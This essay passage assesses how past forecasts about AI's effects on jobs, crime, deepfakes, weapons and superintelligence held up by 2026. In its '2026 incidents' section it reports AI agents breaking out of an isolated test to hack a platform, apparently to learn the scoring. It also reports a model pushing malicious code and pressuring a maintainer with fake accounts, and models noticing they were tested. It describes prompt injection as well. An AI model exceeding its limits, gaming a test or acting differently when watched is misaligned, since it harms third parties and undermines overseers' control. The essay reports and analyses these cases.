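The sum covers the occupation's activities that make up at least 0.05% of Copilot use, which is the condition on $f_j$. Each activity contributes the product of its importance to the occupation ($w_{ij}$), the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the task ($c_j$), and the share in which it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity ($s_j$). Suppose a job is 60% writing letters and 40% lifting boxes. If Copilot completes 90% of letter-writing tasks and can help with at least a moderate part of the work half the time, the job scores 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27, because lifting boxes adds nothing. The researchers calculate one score for what users were trying to do and another for what Copilot did, then average them.

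Broady and colleagues put these scores beside the ones from 2013. The two aren't on the same scale, since one is a probability of full automation and the other an index of usefulness, but their rankings can be compared:

| Occupation | Automation risk, 2013 | Copilot score, 2024 | Change in jobs, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 4% | 0.45 | +4% |
| Mathematicians | 5% | 0.39 | −16% |
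| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 0.49 | −9% |
| Dishwashers | 77% | 0.02 | −8% |
| Roofers | 90% | 0.01 | +5% |

For these five jobs, the order is almost reversed. Frey and Osborne had rated writers and mathematicians among the safest workers in the economy, and a chatbot can now help with much of what they do. It can do almost nothing for a roofer. (The two rankings don't always disagree. Telemarketers scored 99% in 2013 and have one of the higher Copilot scores, 0.40.)

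The creative bottleneck has changed the most. In a 2024 experiment that Broady and colleagues cite, people rated ChatGPT's jokes as at least as funny as jokes written by people. Frey and Osborne had reasoned that creativity was hard to automate because nobody could specify it in rules, but a language model learns from examples instead.

Social intelligence has also proved a weaker barrier than expected, at least in text. In a 2025 study, several language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people. But choosing the best answer about someone's feelings is easier than calming a frightened patient, and AI has replaced few people whose work depends on trust. Dexterity remains the strongest barrier, even though robots have improved greatly. Home health aides and nursing assistants score only 0.04 on the Copilot measure, and construction workers 0.07.

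The link between pay and exposure has nearly disappeared. Frey and Osborne's scores were much higher for low-paid jobs, whereas Tomlinson and colleagues found that better-paid jobs were slightly more exposed, with a correlation of 0.13 between wages and AI applicability. Among low-paid workers, shop assistants rank fairly high in the newer study and cleaners rank near the bottom.

A high exposure score doesn't mean a job will disappear. From 2019 to 2024, employment grew by 4% in the occupations with the highest Copilot scores and fell by about 1% in those with the lowest. Tomlinson and colleagues give the example of cash machines, which took over a central task of bank tellers. The number of tellers still rose, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them.

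Changes for single occupations should also be read with caution. The Bureau's figures for 2019 include only about 2,900 mathematicians, so a 16% fall is fewer than 500 people, and it came before AI was proving difficult theorems. The fall for interpreters and translators is more suggestive of an effect from AI, because the same occupation had grown by 49% between 2008 and 2018. But the pandemic may explain part of the fall, because it cancelled many meetings and trips that would have needed an interpreter.

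Businesses also had less than two years to adapt to chatbots by 2024. The Copilot data predate AI agents that can carry out long tasks on their own, so the data probably understate how much of the exposed work AI can now do.

### Did the exposure measures of 2018–2019 do better?

Between Frey and Osborne's paper and the release of ChatGPT, several economists built new measures of AI exposure. They mostly asked which tasks AI might affect rather than which whole occupations machines could replace.

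In 2018, Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock published a measure of jobs' "suitability for machine learning". According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), they had online workers rate 2,069 work activities on 23 factors, such as whether data was available and whether mistakes would be costly. The average scores for 923 occupations ranged only from 2.83 to 3.91 on a scale of 1 to 5. Almost every job looked moderately suitable, so the measure did little to distinguish between them. Frey and Osborne's scores, by contrast, were widely spread and strongly linked to low pay, according to *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019).

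Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans linked progress in areas such as image recognition to the abilities that each occupation needs. Michael Webb compared the wording of AI patents with job descriptions and concluded that AI, unlike robots and earlier software, was aimed at high-skilled work. In November 2019 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, used his measure to argue that better-paid, better-educated workers would be the most exposed to AI. This forecast, made three years before ChatGPT, was a much better guide to where AI would be useful than the White House's wage bands.

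However, none of these measures predicted unemployment risk well on its own when *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2023) tested them against 2010–2020 records from state unemployment offices. Frey and Osborne's scores, for example, were too low for computer and mathematical jobs in California and too high for office jobs in Connecticut. A model that combined all the measures explained 29.1% of the variation. Some of the improvement over single measures may not carry over to new data, because adding inputs to a model never worsens its fit to past data, but the measures do seem to capture different things.

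The newer measures did better at identifying the work that AI would reach. It is still unclear whether they identified the workers it would harm, because the data stop in 2020, before language models could have had much effect.

### Young workers

An occupation's total employment can hide harm to people trying to enter it. An employer who needs fewer junior staff can stop hiring them, and the total may hardly change for years. The 2016 forecasts divided workers by pay and education, and much less by age.

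The strongest evidence of harm comes from Stanford, where Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Their paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so they weren't describing a general loss of jobs.

The Banque de France found a similar but milder pattern in October 2026. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others, but total employment in those occupations hasn't noticeably dropped. We would expect this if employers were cutting back on recruits and keeping their existing staff.

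By contrast, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November 2026 news report by Head Topics. It found that hiring of young people had also slowed in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy alone can cause this, because firms worried about sales usually stop hiring before they lay anyone off.

The Canadian result is a good reason not to blame AI for all graduate unemployment, but it doesn't explain why young workers in jobs exposed to AI have done worse than others in the United States and France. Higher interest rates and over-hiring by technology companies during the pandemic could explain part of the difference, since software jobs are highly exposed and sensitive to borrowing costs. If AI is responsible for the rest, it is affecting some of the educated office workers the White House economists considered fairly safe.

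### The radiologists

The best-known forecast about a single occupation came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who later won a Nobel Prize. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was completely obvious that within five years deep learning would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, though he allowed that it might take ten. Handel quotes a similar prediction from a paper in a leading radiology journal: "in a few years there may be no specialty called radiology".

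Hinton had good evidence about the technology. Image recognition had improved enormously in the previous four years, and hospitals had large digital archives of scans that a program could learn from. Radiologists' high pay also created a strong incentive to replace them.

The number of American radiologists didn't fall. According to American Medical Association figures reproduced by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 36,493 radiologists mainly treated patients in 2016 and 37,068 did in 2019. Their share of all doctors who mainly treated patients fell from 4.35% to 4.26%. Researchers at the Neiman Health Policy Institute, counting only radiologists who treated Medicare patients, found about 37,500 in 2023. They expected the number to grow by about a quarter by 2055 even with no increase in training places.

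Hospitals want more radiologists than they can find. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year and that vacancy rates for radiologists were at an all-time high. Radiologists' average income was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36% over that time, so radiologists' real income rose by roughly 9%.

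AI is nevertheless widely used in radiology. By 2025, American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, over three quarters of all cleared medical AI devices. Most do one narrow job, such as moving the scan of a suspected stroke to the front of the queue, measuring an organ or sharpening an image. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, was using more than 250 AI models across its departments, according to *The New York Times* in May 2025. It also had 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

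In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, radiologists supported by AI detected 29% more cancers than those without it and did 44% fewer readings. The trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. In the other, AI first estimated the risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with AI marking suspicious areas.

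A saving like that could have reduced the number of jobs, but radiologists do much more than read scans. They also advise other doctors, talk to patients, carry out procedures and teach. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that reading images took only 36% of their time. If AI halved that, each radiologist would save 18% of their working time and could handle about 22% more work:

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.5 \times 0.36} \approx 1.22$$

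If demand for radiologists' work grew by 2% a year, it would absorb all the time saved by AI in ten years. An ageing population needs more scans, and faster reading encourages doctors to order more. Legal liability is also an obstacle, since a hospital must decide who is responsible when a program misses a tumour.

Hinton's claim about performance is harder to judge than his advice. By 2021, AI had matched specialists at some narrow tasks, but it couldn't do better than radiologists across the range of scans they read. Even in 2025, on a test of 50 difficult cases, specialists got 83% right and the best general-purpose model got 30%. A newer model reached 51% later that year. AI has improved a great deal after that, so his ten-year limit, which ran out in November 2026, is more open to argument.

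In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had been thinking only of image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected radiologists to work with AI, which would make them more efficient and accurate.

The Executive Office of the President predicted something close to this in December 2016. It said that AI might improve the early detection of some cancers, but that patients would still need a person to understand their symptoms and guide them through treatment. Its example, IBM's Watson, failed commercially in medicine, but the office was right about how the work would be divided.

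Hinton's clarification may make his view of the technology defensible, but it doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists. An American doctor usually needs five years of training after medical school to become a radiologist. If hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have ended around 2021, and patients would now be waiting much longer for their results.

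## How did warnings and reassurances about AI risks hold up?

Forecasters of 2014–2018 disagreed about AI's dangers at least as much as about its effect on jobs. Some warned that criminals, armies and propagandists would soon use AI. Others warned that machines might one day escape human control. The warnings about misuse were mostly right, though several came true later than expected. Nobody can yet judge the warnings about human extinction, but some of the arguments for dismissing them look much weaker than they did in 2016.

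### The malicious-use report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018) gave the most detailed warning about misuse. Its 26 authors came from universities, AI companies and policy groups. They considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, so their horizon ended in early 2023. They called their scenarios "not intended to be definitive forecasts" and gave no probabilities, so a Brier score can't be calculated. But they repeatedly wrote that they "expect" certain changes, which can be checked.

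Their main argument was about the cost of labour. Most attackers had to choose between reaching many people and fooling a large share of them. An ordinary phishing email, meant to trick people into giving up passwords or money, goes to millions and fools very few. Spear phishing, which uses personal details to target one person, works much better, but somebody has to research the victim and write the message.

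Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tailored message works 5% of the time. If it costs $20 of labour, it pays only against victims from whom the attacker can expect to take more than

$$\frac{\$20}{0.05} = \$400$$

If AI cuts the cost to ten cents, the threshold falls to $2, and almost everyone becomes worth attacking. Brundage and colleagues applied the same reasoning to hacking, surveillance and propaganda. They expected attacks to become more effective, more precisely targeted, harder to trace, and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems.

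| Expectation | Early 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Digital:** automated, personalised phishing | Possible, with little evidence of wide use | Right |
| AI finds software flaws and automates hacking | Mostly in research | Right |
| Criminals imitate voices | A few large frauds | Right |
| Attackers exploit flaws in AI systems | Mostly in research | Right, though often by a method the authors didn't describe |
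| **Physical:** small groups do more damage with AI-guided robots | Drones common, AI guidance rare | Right for armies, little evidence for terrorists |
| Attack outpaces defence | Right for drones | Right for drones |
| **Political:** states automate surveillance | Right | Right |
| Realistic fake videos of leaders | Right, with little effect | Right, with limited effect on elections |
| Personalised disinformation sways voters | Not shown | AI persuades well, but no known election turned on it |

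### Cyberattacks and fraud

In early 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. They cited a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected one within 12 months. That forecast is hard to score, because a victim usually can't tell whether a person or a program wrote a phishing email.

The first clear cases were frauds. In 2019, criminals used a fake recording of a chief executive's voice to steal hundreds of thousands of dollars from a British energy company, according to *Deepfakes Go Mainstream*. In 2020, the Carnegie Endowment still judged the financial threat from synthetic media to be low. ChatGPT came out less than three months before the five years ended, and security researchers soon found criminals discussing how to use it. By early 2023, most of the predicted attacks were possible, but few were common.

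The evidence became much stronger afterwards. In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues, 54% of people clicked a link in phishing emails that AI had researched and written, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for a generic email. The experiment had 101 participants, but it tested the central claim of the 2018 report almost exactly. The same year, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were fakes.

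Some frauds now reach large audiences. Engadget's *More people watched a fake NVIDIA livestream than the real thing* describes a stream in which an AI-generated version of the company's chief executive promoted a cryptocurrency scheme. The fake stream's live viewer count went as high as 100,000, while the real event had about 20,000 viewers. These counts don't show how many people believed the fake or lost money, and bots can inflate them.

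Hacking followed a similar path. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. The company estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. The attackers got into only a few of the targets, and some of the passwords Claude reported finding didn't work.

That case went against one expectation in the 2018 report. The attack was easier to trace than it might have been because the hackers used a company's service and the company could read the records. Brundage and colleagues had themselves suggested studying such central access as a safeguard, but it offers no protection against attackers who download a model and run it on their own computers.

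Forecasters were right that attackers would target AI systems, but they wrote mainly about corrupted training data and specially altered images. Attackers have since relied heavily on prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in a web page or email for an AI assistant to read and obey. This method requires an assistant that can follow written instructions, and no good ones existed in 2018.

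### Physical attacks

The scenarios involving physical attacks have come true the least. In one, terrorists hide a bomb in a cleaning robot and smuggle it into a government ministry, where the robot uses face recognition to find the finance minister. No such attack is known to have happened. Militant groups and drug cartels use cheap drones, as the Islamic State already did before 2018, but people steer nearly all of them.

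Armies have come closer to the predictions. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service hid 117 drones in trucks and launched them at air bases deep inside Russia. Pilots flew the drones remotely, and Ukrainian officials said AI could take over when the signal failed.

Brundage and colleagues also expected AI to give unskilled people abilities that once took training. Las Vegas police said that a man who blew up a truck outside a hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. But he was a special forces soldier, so the case is little evidence of what AI lets novices do.

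Their forecast about defence held up better. They thought attack would outpace defence for a time, because protecting against drones costs more than the drones do. In late 2023 American warships fired missiles costing about $2 million each at Houthi drones costing a few thousand dollars.

### Surveillance and persuasion

Automated surveillance was the safest political prediction, since China was already building it. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from Xinjiang and found that the system behind it flagged people for lawful behaviour, such as using too much electricity.

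AI persuasion took longer to develop. Brundage and colleagues thought AI might let propagandists send each voter the right message at the right time, but in 2023 there was little sign that this worked. A study of nearly 77,000 British people, published in *Science* in December 2025, found that chatbots could shift political opinions but that tailoring arguments to the individual added little. Training the models to persuade made much more difference.

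By 2026 AI was better at persuasion than skilled people. In June Hackenburg and colleagues reported that it out-persuaded debating champions and was nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But in November Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla reported that a chatbot that covertly argued against users' views for eight weeks moved opinion by only about 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points, but a propagandist still has to get people to sit down for one.

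### The deepfake wager

A deepfake is a realistic video, image or recording, made with AI, of something that didn't happen. In June 2018 several researchers bet on whether one would cause a political scandal that year. According to Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections* (2018), those betting yes would win if, before the end of 2018, a deepfake disrupted an election campaign somewhere in the world and got more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it. Rebecca Crootof, a Yale law researcher who co-wrote the malicious-use report, bet that it would happen.

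*Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (Climateer Investing, 2018) describes a bet on whether a deepfake video would cause a scandal. The stakes were Manhattan cocktails for the believers and tiki drinks for the doubters. Tim Hwang, who ran an AI ethics programme at Harvard and MIT, asked at the time why nobody had seen such a video yet, when the motive for making one seemed obvious.

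No video is known to have met the terms of the bet, so the doubters won. In December, Hwang (2018) noted in *Don't Worry About Deepfakes. Worry About Why People Fall for Them* that deepfakes had played no part in the American midterm elections, and bet that they would play no significant part in 2020 either. He was also right about 2020. The misleading video that attracted the most attention in November 2018 showed a CNN reporter at a White House press conference. Part of it had simply been sped up, as InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* explains.

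Suspicion of deepfakes caused trouble before deepfakes themselves did. At the end of 2018, the president of Gabon, who had been ill for months, appeared in a New Year video that looked odd to many viewers. Opponents called it a deepfake, and a week later soldiers attempted a coup. Later forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation. Brundage and colleagues had foreseen this problem, writing that good forgeries would make it easier for people to deny real evidence.

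As the five-year forecast period ended, the worst predicted harms had not occurred. In a 2022 article collected by the AI Incident Database, Sam Gregory of the human-rights group Witness said "the state we're at is nowhere near" the disaster scenarios of 2018, such as a fake video of Kim Jong-un declaring nuclear war.

The elections of 2024 were a harder test, because by then anyone could make a convincing fake. The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven’t Destroyed Democracy—Yet* (2024) found no significant disruption in Taiwan, India, Britain or France. In New Hampshire, a fake recording of President Biden's voice told people not to vote, but officials saw no effect on turnout. When Biden phoned Kamala Harris after leaving the race, some Republicans claimed AI had generated his voice.

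The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* found that half of the cases it studied were not meant to deceive. Each of the other 39 would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. This is good evidence that AI wasn't necessary for those fakes, but it doesn't rule out harm from fakes made in large numbers. At $300 each, 10,000 fakes would cost $3 million to make without AI and very little with it.

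The most common harm was pornography made without the subject's consent, which the 2018 report mentioned only briefly. *Deepfakes Go Mainstream* cites a 2019 count in which it made up 96% of deepfake videos online, mostly of famous women. Brundage and colleagues knew about these videos but treated them mainly as an early sign that people would stop trusting what they saw. In January 2026, regulators in several countries began investigating Elon Musk's chatbot Grok because people were using it to digitally undress others in photographs, including children. The fakes have also become very hard to spot. When Science Friday asked the forensics expert Hany Farid whether they were now basically indistinguishable from real media, he said they were and cited his laboratory's tests.

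### Autonomous weapons

In July 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers, along with public figures such as Stephen Hawking, signed an open letter against autonomous weapons. They meant weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, such as armed quadcopters that search for people who match a description. The signatories thought that deploying them was practically, if not legally, "feasible within years, not decades".

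The claim was right, though part of it was already true, because Israel's Harpy drone had been able to find and attack radar stations by itself since the 1990s. Finding people or vehicles on a crowded battlefield is much harder.

The first widely reported case came less than five years later. A United Nations panel wrote in 2021 that forces in Libya had used weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel said the drones were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. It didn't establish that the drones had chosen their own targets in that battle or that they had killed anyone, and the manufacturer said a person must approve each attack.

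The evidence from Ukraine is better. In October 2023 *New Scientist* reported a Ukrainian company's claim that its drones had attacked Russian vehicles on a small scale without human oversight. In July 2024 *The New York Times* described drones that follow and hit a target on their own after a pilot selects it. The drones in the second report don't meet the letter's definition, because a person still chooses the target. But letting the drone choose would be a small change, and radio jamming gives both armies a strong reason to make it.

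The signatories also wanted a ban. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues thought a strong ban was unlikely in the near term because important states opposed it, and the five years they considered passed without a treaty.

### The case for worrying about superintelligence

The other great fear of the period, besides misuse, was that a very capable machine could do enormous harm even if its makers meant well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the fullest case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that intelligence doesn't bring good values with it, so a highly intelligent machine could pursue almost any goal. The machine could achieve nearly any goal more easily if it had more resources and wasn't switched off. A machine with the wrong goal might therefore cooperate while it was weak and resist once it was strong enough to win.

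Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", because machines could redesign themselves much faster than people evolve.

Stuart Russell gave a more technical version, which AI Impacts put to respondents in the 2016 survey. Suppose people care about $n$ things, but the machine's objective includes only $k$ of them:

$$\max f(x_1, \dots, x_k), \qquad k < n$$

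A machine has a reason to completely sacrifice anything left out of its objective if doing so helps even slightly with that objective. For example, a system told only to deliver parcels as fast as possible has no reason to slow down for pedestrians. Russell said the problem was the ability to make good decisions and had nothing to do with consciousness.

About two thirds of the researchers thought his argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but only a third thought it was at least as valuable to work on as other problems in AI. Nearly half wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, and 11% thought its priority was already too high.

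The survey also produced the period's best-known risk estimate. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would eventually exist, then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median answer for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%. Katja Grace, who led the survey, thought a 5% chance of something that terrible deserved special attention, but added that the figure could reflect people's difficulty with small probabilities. The median was 5% again when her team repeated the survey in 2023.

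### The case for not worrying yet

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, gave the most famous reassurance. He said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation there might be a problem someday, but people hadn't landed on Mars yet, so he saw no way to work on it productively.

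Others wrote to the White House in 2016, and MIRI collected some of their responses. A special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery wrote that superintelligence was decades away and might never come. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI rested on the mistaken idea that machines could become sentient, and that AI "operates within the parameters that humans permit". The Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that there was no known risk of a runaway AI. It cited OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, as an example of how far ahead the private sector was in thinking about the issue.

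The main American association of AI researchers reported that most researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. But it also called safety research urgent and suggested that government might need to limit the speed and scale of some automated decisions.

The reassurers' best argument was that general AI was far away, and many researchers found it convincing. The argument is still unresolved, as are the forecast dates for human-level AI. Of the 74 people in the 2016 survey who described the public's misunderstandings about AI risk, 13 said that the public underestimated how far away general AI was, and only two said that the public overestimated it.

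Ng's claim that nobody could usefully work on such a distant problem has fared worse. Bostrom's institute had sent the White House a list of four research topics, including how to supervise a system when human feedback is scarce and how to learn what people want from their behaviour. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, motivated partly by such concerns, taught programs to perform tasks by asking people which of two attempts they preferred. Within about five years, the method had become one of the most useful in the industry, and OpenAI had used it to train ChatGPT.

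### Was the right policy the same either way?

The National Science and Technology Council took a middle position in October 2016. It wrote that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It recommended addressing existing security, privacy and safety risks while funding research on longer-term ones. President Obama was also reassuring that year, saying that if general AI was three or five decades away, later generations would be able to see it coming.

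The argument works for some policies and fails for others. Let $B$ be a policy's benefit from reducing today's risks, $C$ its cost, $p$ the chance that the extreme fears are justified, $H$ the harm in that case, and $r$ the fraction of that harm the policy would prevent. The policy is worth adopting if

$$B + p\,r\,H > C$$

When $B$ is larger than $C$, a policy is worth adopting whatever the value of $p$. Better computer security and research into why AI systems fail are examples, and such policies were most of what a government could sensibly do in 2016. But suppose that delaying a powerful model has a cost $C$ of 100 and an ordinary benefit $B$ of 20. The delay makes sense only if $p\,r\,H$ is above 80, so a government has to decide how seriously to take the fears.

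By 2026 governments faced decisions of the second kind. According to Lawfare in October 2026, an American executive order in June called for voluntary government access to top models for up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three major proposals in Congress in December. One would require approval before an advanced model's release, and another would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. None is law. Since August 2025, European law has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks.

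A defender of the Council could point out that testing models before release also addresses hacking and other existing dangers. Such testing would be worthwhile even if superintelligence were impossible, but a limit on the growth of capabilities is much harder to justify without the fear of superintelligence.

The Council's advice was also weak on timing. A government that thought general AI might arrive within 15 years had reason in 2016 to start building expertise and the power to inspect laboratories, since both take years. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes only in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT. The Council recommended watching for milestones, but as the earlier sections showed, nobody in government kept that up. So its advice was reasonable for the next few years, but it depended more on the belief that general AI was decades away than the phrase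 "whether or not" suggests.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 a large number of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. They were supposed to be isolated, but they communicated with each other and many joined the attack. METR, which investigated in August, concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test would be scored.

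During a test by the UK AI Security Institute the same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge of the project. The institute said no harm resulted.

These cases make it hard to maintain that AI simply operates within the limits people set. The agents didn't need to be sentient to exceed those limits. Bostrom's institute included reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, in the list of research topics it sent to the White House. The standard example in 2016 was a cleaning robot that covers up a mess instead of cleaning it. Andrew Critch of MIRI warned in his own response that powerful systems might find "creative" ways around the constraints on them.

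But Bostrom's argument requires a machine that seeks lasting power and can defeat people's attempts to stop it. The agents METR described had a far narrower aim, and people stopped them. In the British test, the institute had given the model internet access and turned off the model's safeguards against hacking, so its behaviour may not be typical of ordinary use.

The incidents weaken the case for the Niskanen Center's confidence in companies. In November 2026, OpenAI's own leaders called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

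### The forecasts of extinction

The survey's 5% estimate is for the long run after high-level machine intelligence exists. No such intelligence exists yet, so the ten years since 2016 can't test the estimate. Bostrom, Hawking and Russell didn't forecast a catastrophe by 2026 either.

Ten safe years would say little even about someone who had. Suppose that one forecaster in 2016 gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2026, another gave no chance at all, and an observer thought each equally likely to be right. After ten years without a catastrophe, the observer's confidence in the first forecaster should be

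$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.98}{0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.495$$

It has fallen from 50% to 49.5%. Many more safe years would hardly change this if most of the danger comes after machines overtake people.

Smaller failures are more informative, because researchers can count them and repeat the conditions. When the UK institute replayed its July test, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 had. But they also stated more often that they were being tested, which makes the lower attack rate less encouraging.

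## Which forecasters and methods did better?

Most warnings about AI's dangers came without probabilities, so nobody can use them to compare forecasters' accuracy. Some other forecasts have Brier scores, which look almost identical. The 2016 survey's milestone forecasts scored 0.21 after 5.5 years. Miles Brundage gave his own forecasts a score of 0.22 in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018). Users of the forecasting website Metaculus later scored 0.21 on questions about AI.

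This near-tie means little, because Brier scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable. The survey's respondents looked years ahead, Brundage looked one year ahead, and Metaculus users could change their forecasts as news came in.

Hardly anyone ran a contest between 2014 and 2018 in which forecasters answered the same questions about AI, so the best direct comparisons are more recent. For the earlier years, there is some evidence from forecasters who used several methods, although they usually used them on different questions.

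### Atari scores in 2017

Brundage, who was first author of the malicious-use report, published a list of forecasts in January 2017 and graded it a year later. Several were about old Atari video games, which labs used to test learning programs. Researchers scaled the scores so random play earned 0% and a professional game tester earned 100%. When he made the forecasts, the best program's median score across the games was about 150%, or about 250% with separate tuning for each game.

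Brundage plotted the scores from earlier years and extended the lines by eye. He gave an 80% chance that the best median at the end of 2017 would be between 300% and 500%, and a 60% chance that it would be between 400% and 500%. He also gave a 60% chance that the best mean would be between 1,500% and 4,000%. All three forecasts came true. DeepMind's Ape-X system reached a median of 434%.

He did worse when he relied on other people's enthusiasm. He gave a 60% chance that programs would beat people on most speech recognition tests, and a 70% chance that they would clearly beat people at *Montezuma's Revenge*, an especially hard Atari game. Neither happened, and he concluded that he had deferred too much to a few optimistic experts. He also gave a 70% chance of a "really impressive" result in transfer learning, largely because the field was fashionable. That didn't happen either.

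His eleven settled forecasts fall into three groups by the reasons he gave:

| Basis of the forecast | Forecasts | Came true | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends in Atari scores | 3 | 3 | 0.12 |
| Optimistic experts or a fashionable field | 3 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Other reasons | 5 | 4 | 0.12 |

(The overall score is 0.21, slightly better than the 0.22 he published. His sum has a twelfth term, for a forecast he had said he would leave out.)

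The trend forecasts succeed only on a generous reading. Marc Bellemare, an Atari specialist who helped with the grading, said that none of the three forecasts would have come true if programs had been limited to the computing power of earlier ones. The best median with comparable resources was 223%. Under that limit, the trend forecasts would also score 0.45. Brundage had set no such limit, so it is right to grade the forecasts as true, but the trend continued partly because researchers used far more computing power.

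He also knew Atari research well and speech recognition poorly, so his results can't separate the benefit of extending a trend from the benefit of knowing the subject.

### Ten years for Go

In May 2014 *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom when a program would beat the best Go players on equal terms. His program Crazy Stone had just beaten a professional who gave it a four-stone head start. "Maybe ten years," he said, adding that he didn't like to make predictions. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later.

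A trend in the ratings could have given the same answer, although people often use this story to show that expert intuition is unreliable. In *Superintelligence*, also published in 2014, Bostrom noted that Go programs had been improving by about one dan, or grade, a year, and wrote that at that rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. The programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the ratings in 2011 and expected programs to overtake people in about four years, which was a year too early. Forecasters who extended Go ratings could thus have reached dates from 2015 to the mid-2020s, depending on which years of ratings they used.

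Extrapolation had worked much better for chess. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line to predict that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov that year.

Chess programs had improved for thirty years mainly by searching through more moves on faster computers, and Deep Blue took the same approach. AlphaGo used neural networks, which were new to champion Go programs, and ran on far more hardware than its predecessors. Extrapolating from the older programs' ratings could not have predicted that change. The chess extrapolation is also famous because it worked, and few textbooks include ones that failed.

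### Brooks's yearly scorecards

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his 2018 predictions had held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall. His best results are on driverless cars. He had collected twenty forecasts that industry executives made at about the same time, and by his account none of the eighteen due by the end of 2025 had come true. He chose which executives to include, but his cautious dates were plainly more accurate than the companies' promises.

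Brooks based his dates on how quickly earlier technologies had moved from research to wide use. He also avoided subjects he didn't know. In 2018 he almost included a prediction of when the price of Bitcoin, then above $12,000, would fall to $200, but he left it out because he had no experience with such prices. This was wise, but it means his published record omits some of his worse guesses.

Some of his grades are open to dispute. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like such a service "8 years earlier than I predicted". He doesn't count his prediction as a miss, because remote staff sometimes help the cars and passengers have less choice of where to get out than in an ordinary taxi.

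Brooks's point about drop-offs is reasonable, but he has applied his point about remote staff inconsistently. In his mid-2026 review, he agreed to count services with remote help when judging another prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach fifty of the hundred biggest US cities before 2028. He left the 2032 prediction open. If remote help is acceptable in both cases, the limits on drop-off points are the only reason not to call the 2032 prediction a clear miss.

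He also marked the fifty-city prediction correct early, reasoning that Waymo would be in ten cities by the end of 2026 and couldn't expand fivefold in a year. By October, Waymo was in 15. Fifty cities by the end of 2027 still looks unlikely, but the prediction remains open.

Brooks predicted that a widely accepted "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody was already working on it. He counts large language models as that next big thing, which became famous in 2023 and grew out of the 2017 paper on transformers. But language models are deep learning, and he describes them as built on the same kind of network with many more layers. He was right about how quickly a new idea would take hold, but his prediction was wrong if we take "beyond deep learning" literally.

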